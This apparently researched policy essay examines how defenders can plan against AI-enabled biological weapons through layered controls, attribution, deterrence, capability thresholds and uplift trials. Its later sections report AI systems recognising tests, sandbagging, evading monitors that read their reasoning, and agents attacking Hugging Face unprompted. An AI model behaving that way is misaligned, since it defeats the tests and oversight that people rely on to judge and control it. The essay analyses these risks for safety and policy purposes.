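In August 2026 RAND published a strategy that combines many of these measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes nine of them, which would control access to information, make materials harder to obtain, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. The strategy covers actors from lone individuals to state-backed groups. Guerra, its lead author, called it a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches."

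ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that restricting access to information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state program, which has to be deterred instead.

Suppose that controls on information, controls on materials and detection each stop half of the lone attackers who reach them. If the three work independently, one lone attacker in eight gets through. A state with its own scientists and factories might pass the controls on information and materials every time, so only detection could stop it, and half of its attempts would get through. Stricter controls on materials would stop more lone attackers but would not stop more attempts by such a state.

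A defender can therefore build all the layers without knowing who will attack, but deciding how much to spend on each requires some idea of which attackers are likely. Under RAND's strategy, the defender must judge what kinds of attacker it may face and, for deterrence, what they want, but doesn't have to name one enemy.

Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. In September, after scientists had used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026) made a capability planner's argument in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building the layers of defense before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

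### Attribution

To attribute an outbreak, investigators need early samples, a record of how the disease spread, and reference material for determining whether someone engineered the agent. Laboratories leave traces in the DNA they modify because each has its own habits and preferred tools. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system correctly identified the laboratory behind 81.9 percent of a set of engineered DNA samples.

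That is impressive, but nearly one answer in five is still wrong, which is far too many for a government deciding whether to retaliate. The competition also used plasmids, small loops of DNA that laboratories share widely. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that such a system can identify only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and that most laboratories working with dangerous pathogens are missing from the public collections. They estimate that the data would have to grow tenfold to a hundredfold.

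Attribution does not require a motive, but knowledge of motives can make it much more reliable. Suppose a test recognizes 90 percent of engineered agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of natural ones. If one outbreak in 100 involves an engineered agent, the probability that a flagged outbreak does is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

If intelligence about a group's plans had already raised the probability to 50%, the same test result would raise it to about 95%. Without that intelligence, investigators would probably need several more tests before they could accuse anyone.

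Past investigations have been slow. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that attributing the outbreak to an accident took nearly twenty years, although the scientific study they cite appeared after fifteen years. An attacker may also try to frame someone else.

Investigators and doctors can hinder each other. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them quickly so that others can develop tests and treatments. American agencies have a protocol for meeting early and settling such conflicts, but no single federal authority oversees it. An intelligence research program called FELIX has developed methods for detecting engineered DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn the program into a permanent service.

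### Deterrence by punishment and by resilience

Governments have traditionally hoped to deter biological attacks by threatening to punish the attackers. The United States, Britain, France and Russia reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter some non-nuclear attacks, according to the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024).

The threat of punishment deters only an attacker who expects to be identified and has something to lose. The network's *Beyond nuclear deterrence new approaches for tackling non nuclear strategic threats* notes that punishment requires clear attribution, which may be impossible when many kinds of actor could have carried out the attack. INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2 Bold Bolstering of Deterrence and Defense* explains that the delay between a release and the first illnesses makes attribution harder. A government could lose its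 cities, its economy or its hold on power, but a small group that expects to die has none of these to lose.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose deterrence by resilience. An attacker has less reason to expect success against a country that detects an outbreak early, treats people quickly and recovers soon. They hope this would discourage attacks even when nobody could identify the attacker. Their plan covers prevention, detection, attribution and recovery, and they argue that the biotechnology industry it requires would also make the country richer.

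Their new strategy of resilience is largely a form of deterrence by denial, although they present it as an alternative. They define denial as keeping an adversary from obtaining a capability or achieving its objectives, and a country that recovers quickly keeps an attacker from achieving its objectives. The strategy adds an emphasis on what happens after the first people fall ill. It also retains an element of punishment, since they want better attribution partly so that attackers will fear exposure. INSS's *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* likewise calls for both resilience and the ability to identify attackers.

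A simple model shows how the two kinds of deterrence fit together. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will attack if

p × G > C + q × L

Here p is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the resources an attempt takes, q is the chance of punishment, and L is how much the punishment would hurt. Resilience lowers p and may lower G, while attribution raises q.

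Suppose p is 0.5, G is 100, C is 10, q is 0.2 and L is 100. The attacker expects to gain 50 and lose 30, so attacks. If resilience cuts p to 0.25, the expected gain falls to 25 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Better attribution could also prevent the attack. With p still at 0.5, raising q to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to 60, above the expected gain of 50.

### Attackers who do not fear failure

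If the attacker doesn't care about punishment, L is zero. Even with resilience, the expected gain of 25 is then greater than C, which is 10, and the attack goes ahead. An attacker who doesn't fear infection, such as an AI, also has a lower C. If C is zero, or if the attacker values the attempt itself, even a 1 percent chance of success may be enough.

Resilience would still save lives in these cases. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, cutting its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers expected deaths from 500 to 250, although it deters nobody. Faster treatment might also reduce deaths from a successful attack. A government that planned only to deter would miss this benefit, and might cut the hospital budget if it decided that its most likely enemies were fanatics whom resilience would not deter.

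Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. A secret stockpile of drugs can save lives, but it can't deter anyone. Falsely claiming to have a stockpile might deter an attacker until they learned the truth. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to advertise its ability to trace attacks, because an attacker who isn't sure of staying hidden may decide not to risk it. A misinformed or overconfident attacker might attack anyway.

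This is a problem for their strategy, because they expect AI to give dangerous abilities to people with fewer inhibitions than the governments that had them before. The threat of failure or punishment is least likely to stop these attackers. The case for hospitals and monitoring is stronger than the word "deterrence" suggests, because it doesn't depend on the attacker being rational or afraid. There is little direct evidence that resilience deters anyone, because attackers who give up seldom explain why.

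The table compares what each measure requires defenders to know, and how far the United States had put it into practice by late 2026.

| Measure | What defenders need to know or assume | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air and respirators | The disease spreads through the air | Voluntary building standard |
| Surveillance | Nothing about the attacker | Uneven coverage, with funding cuts partly blocked in court |
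| Vaccines and treatments | Which disease it is, or which family it belongs to | Stockpiles for some diseases, with cuts to mRNA projects |
| Screening of DNA orders | Which sequences are dangerous | Condition of federal research funding, in full from October 2027 |
| Screening of customers | Whether the buyer is legitimate | Same as for orders |
| Limits on AI and data | Which users are legitimate, and that the model obeys its developers | Mostly voluntary |
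| Attribution | Which laboratories and groups could be responsible | Research tools but no permanent national service |
| Punishment | Who attacked and what they fear losing | Threats against states, including nuclear ones |

### The norm against biological weapons

Most governments regard biological weapons as shameful. This restraint, which the table leaves out, works almost entirely on motives. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, decades before the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on governments' wish to avoid disgrace and on their belief that others will comply.

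Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that the states most able to make biological weapons have largely chosen not to use them, because they feared condemnation, harm to their own people, or both. Many of the actors who did want to use them, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, failed in repeated attempts. Defenders have therefore benefited from a negative correlation between capability and motivation.

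This correlation affects what happens when more people gain the capability. Suppose that 10,000 people could carry out a serious attack, and that one in a million of them would want to. The expected number of willing attackers is 0.01. Suppose that AI then raises the number of capable people to a million, and that one in 100,000 of the newcomers would want to attack. The expected number of willing attackers rises to about 9.9. Capability has spread to a hundred times as many people, but the number of likely attackers has grown almost a thousandfold, because the newcomers are less restrained. (All these numbers are invented.)

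A planner who looked only at capability would count the million people but miss the change in their restraint, and would see no benefit in strengthening the norm. In Singer's formula, a norm that halves intent also halves the threat, but a planner who has set intent to 1 gets the same score with or without the norm. The planner might then cut the budget for diplomacy, or approve secret research that alarms other countries, without noticing that either could weaken the norm.

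The norm did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret biological weapons program, which became public only in the 1990s. It is also hard to know how much the norm influences other governments, because a government may avoid biological weapons when it thinks they are useless or too dangerous to its own side.

The norm also might not restrain someone who wanted to shock the world or an AI indifferent to human opinion. But either might need help from scientists, suppliers or technicians who do care about the norm, and those people can obstruct the attacker by refusing to take part or by reporting what they have seen.

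## Whether capability is easier to measure than motive

An attacker who needs help from scientists is easier to stop than one who can get the same help from an AI model, so defenders want to know how much a model can do. Military planners preferred to plan against capabilities partly because they could observe them, for example by counting missiles in satellite photographs. AI developers can't observe a model's capabilities this way. They have to test the model, and the results sometimes surprise them.

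### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Several leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities in advance and the safeguards the company will add when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that might do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. For the higher threshold, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

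OpenAI has two similar levels, High and Critical. Both companies' definitions refer to the attacker's training or resources but not to the attacker's aims, so they are close to pure capability-based planning.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed a capability threshold, but the model had done so well on tests that the company could no longer rule that out, so it called the move a precaution. In June, OpenAI executives warned that the company's coming models would soon reach the High level, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes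 this as a pattern among AI companies that year.

These companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe, which is sensible when the first proof of danger might be an attack. But a High rating given for that reason doesn't establish that a model can help a novice build a weapon. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about Anthropic's June 2026 release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to build one. Anthropic still treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold.

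Whether models cross the higher threshold is now in doubt as well. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

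Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November models as the same system. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

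The thresholds also change. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced state programs, and in 2026 it revised the one for new weapons. In its July policy, the company admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, but people may disagree about what counts as strong.

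The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

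Safeguards also have to be switched on, and measuring a model better does not ensure that they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

### From question tests to controlled trials

The cheapest way to measure a model's knowledge is to ask it questions and have a computer grade the answers. Epoch AI examined companies' reports on their models and found that such tests made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on one widely used set of questions about laboratory problems, while virologists answering within their own specialties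 scored 22.1 percent.

Other tests require the model to do some work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents choose and operate specialized biology software. The agents managed the first steps, so they could make the software usable by people with less expertise, but the study used toy tasks.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some newer tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't simply remember the answers. In another, the model carries out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms.

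None of these tests measures uplift, which is the difference AI makes to what a person can do. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots produced worrying information within an hour, but the exercise could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine. To find out, researchers need a controlled trial in which they randomly give some people the internet alone and others the internet plus an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do.

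| Trial | Participants | Task | Overall result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen small teams | Written plans | No significant difference | Very few teams |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written answers | Up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students | Not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plans | 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, 25 percent without | About 13 points either way for each score |
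| Laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 novices | Practical laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 percent without | Success on a typical task between 0.74 and 2.62 times as likely |
| Computer trial, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Between 2.63 and 6.87 times |

The two trials from 2024 are now out of date. In RAND's, teams played attackers, and experts rated how workable their plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, and the models dated from 2023. Anthropic's trial a year later found a big difference in the quality of written plans, which helps explain why the company would not rule out the lower threshold.

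The laboratory trial is the most reassuring because its participants had to do the work instead of describing it. But only four people with AI and five without it finished the main sequence of tasks, so the researchers would probably have missed even a real doubling of the success rate. Chan and colleagues note that the people with AI made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps.

AI helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory tasks. The lowest plausible figure in the computer trial, 2.63, is just above the highest in the laboratory trial, 2.62. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly because the studies measured different things, but the difference fits their conclusion that AI has so far helped more with digital work than physical work. In the computer trial, the AI models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so the novices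 were not getting everything the models could offer.

Some researchers think the trials are too reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, and they want tests based on the steps such a user would have to complete. What people achieve depends partly on how much they want it. A volunteer can go home after a few weeks of failed experiments, while a fanatic might keep trying for years, so researchers cannot leave motive out when they measure human capability.

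### From a test score to an attack

An attacker also needs practical skill, materials and often an organization. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 10 percent chance of producing a workable plan and then a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 40 percent and changes nothing else, the chance of success becomes 4 in 1,000. The attack is four times as likely to succeed even though the novice has gained no practical skill, but it will still almost certainly fail.

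A state laboratory might start with a 90 percent chance of a workable plan and a 50 percent chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 45 percent. Perfect planning would raise this only to 50 percent, a relative gain of about a ninth, but that adds 5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the novice. Chan and colleagues make the same point about states, which may get less relative help from AI but could do more with it. They think lone attackers mostly gain information and help with problems, while groups can combine that information with their members' skills. Insiders may already be able to bypass the checks at their workplace, so safeguards on AI models do less to stop them. Chan and colleagues want researchers to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

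ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) summarizes a RAND tool that rates how severe the result of an AI-designed change to a virus could be, and separately rates how much technical capability an actor would need. A single combined score would hide the difference between severity and ease. Suppose one project scores 4 for severity and 1 for ease, and another scores 2 for both. Multiplying the ratings gives 4 for each project, but only a few advanced laboratories could attempt the first, while many people could attempt the second. Intelligence on those few laboratories would help with the first project, and controls on materials would help more with the second.

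Keeping the two ratings separate also shows where AI changes the danger. A better model might make a project easier without making its result any worse, so analysts would revise only one rating. The tool still depends on their judgment of how much skill a project needs, and an attacker with a better AI model might need less skill than they think.

Test scores can also make attackers look less capable than they are, because a model does more when it can use other software, plan in stages and correct its own mistakes. In one set of tests described by Chan and colleagues, instructions written by an AI model directed a laboratory robot successfully. AI may eventually supply some of the organization that an attack requires too, since OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Practical skill and organization are barriers today, but planners should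 not assume that they will remain so.

### Testing an AI system's motives

The attacker might also be the AI system itself. Developers can study its motives in ways no spy could study a foreign leader's, because they can copy the system, place each copy in a different invented situation and read the reasoning it writes down. METR's investigators learned why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face largely by reading such reasoning.

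Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for misaligned AI. When the danger first becomes plausible, a company might argue mainly that its models cannot carry out serious sabotage. As the models become more capable, the company will probably also need evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. So even under a framework based on capabilities, a company has to consider motive once its models are capable enough.

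Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to make this case. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment the company knows about should do little harm, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior. It also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, including that capabilities and motives might change suddenly as models grow. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

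A model that recognizes a test is a more basic problem, because it may behave well only while people are checking. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so developers cannot fully rely on the reasoning either.

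A simple calculation shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose that one model in ten has dangerous aims. A harmless model always passes a test of its behavior, while a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 20 percent of the time. If a model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test 90 percent of the time and then always behaves well. It passes 92 percent of the time, and the probability that a model which passes is dangerous is

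(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The developers have run the same test and got the same result, but have learned almost nothing. In a September note on tests of an earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take into account any evidence that the model recognized it was being tested.

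A model that recognizes tests can spoil measurements of capability too, because it might fail on purpose to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. By the same arithmetic, a poor score then becomes weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Unlike a missile, which cannot change how large it looks to a satellite, an AI system may influence its own score. This is a problem for capability-based planning, because developers have to know something about the system's motives before they can trust a low score.

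Developers have better ways to check for hidden ability than for hidden motives. They can train a copy of the model on a task and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest it already had the ability. They cannot check motives this way, because training a model to behave well may change the motives they are trying to measure, or merely teach it what they want to see.

A high score on a capability test is also fairly conclusive evidence that a model has the capability, unless the answers leaked. Good behavior is much weaker evidence of good intentions, because a model with any motive can behave well for a while. Capability is therefore easier to demonstrate than good intentions. But it is much harder to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, which a company needs to know before leaving a safeguard off. AI companies struggled to show this in 2025, even without suspecting that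 their models were hiding anything.

Human users' motives are harder to examine than an AI model's capabilities or motives, because companies cannot copy a customer and run tests. Anthropic explained in an account of its biology safeguards that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Its September misuse report (Anthropic, 2026) covers biological cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but can include only the people the company noticed.

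### Building before the results arrive

CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (August 2024) judged that AI had so far had only a marginal effect on biological risk, and cited both of that year's trials. Nine months later, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model crossed a threshold. CNAS may well have been right about the models it considered, but a government that delayed because of its finding would have had very little time left to act.

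Newer models also come out before trial results are published. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time its results came out in February 2026. Testers of a new model have even less time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment that ran from 26 October to 13 November, ending four days before the public release. The testers found no distinct step up in biological capability, but an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in one of the tests. OpenAI corrected this before the release.

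AI models sometimes reach a capability threshold without warning. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Its earlier models had been at the High level.

Experts at a 2025 workshop proposed to deal with such uncertainty through "if–then" rules, in which a measurable warning sign triggers an agreed response. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, report that participants favored such rules because governments could act in time even if they couldn't calculate the full risk. This depends on how long the response takes. If a capability doubles every d months and a defense takes L months to build, a defender who wants to finish in time has to start when the capability is still at

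(dangerous level) / 2^(L/d)

Suppose d is 6. A company that needs one month to install a new filter can wait until the capability reaches about 89 percent of the dangerous level. A government that needs three years to build laboratories and vaccine factories has to start at 1/64 of that level, or less than 2 percent. A trial that would probably miss a doubling has no chance of detecting a danger that small. Real capabilities don't grow this smoothly, and nobody has a scale that can measure 2 percent of the capability needed for a biological attack. But the difference between one month and three years would matter on any realistic growth curve.

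If–then rules therefore suit filters, access controls and other safeguards that companies can add quickly. Governments have to decide on slow physical defenses from a forecast, but they can limit the cost of a wrong forecast by dividing the work into stages. A government could design a vaccine factory, train its staff and sign contracts now, and leave the most expensive construction until the evidence is stronger. This shortens L, so the defender can wait longer before making the largest payment.

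*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while several states and groups raced to build similar weapons. The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or go after particular attackers. Better disease surveillance and early warning still emerged as the most urgent need.
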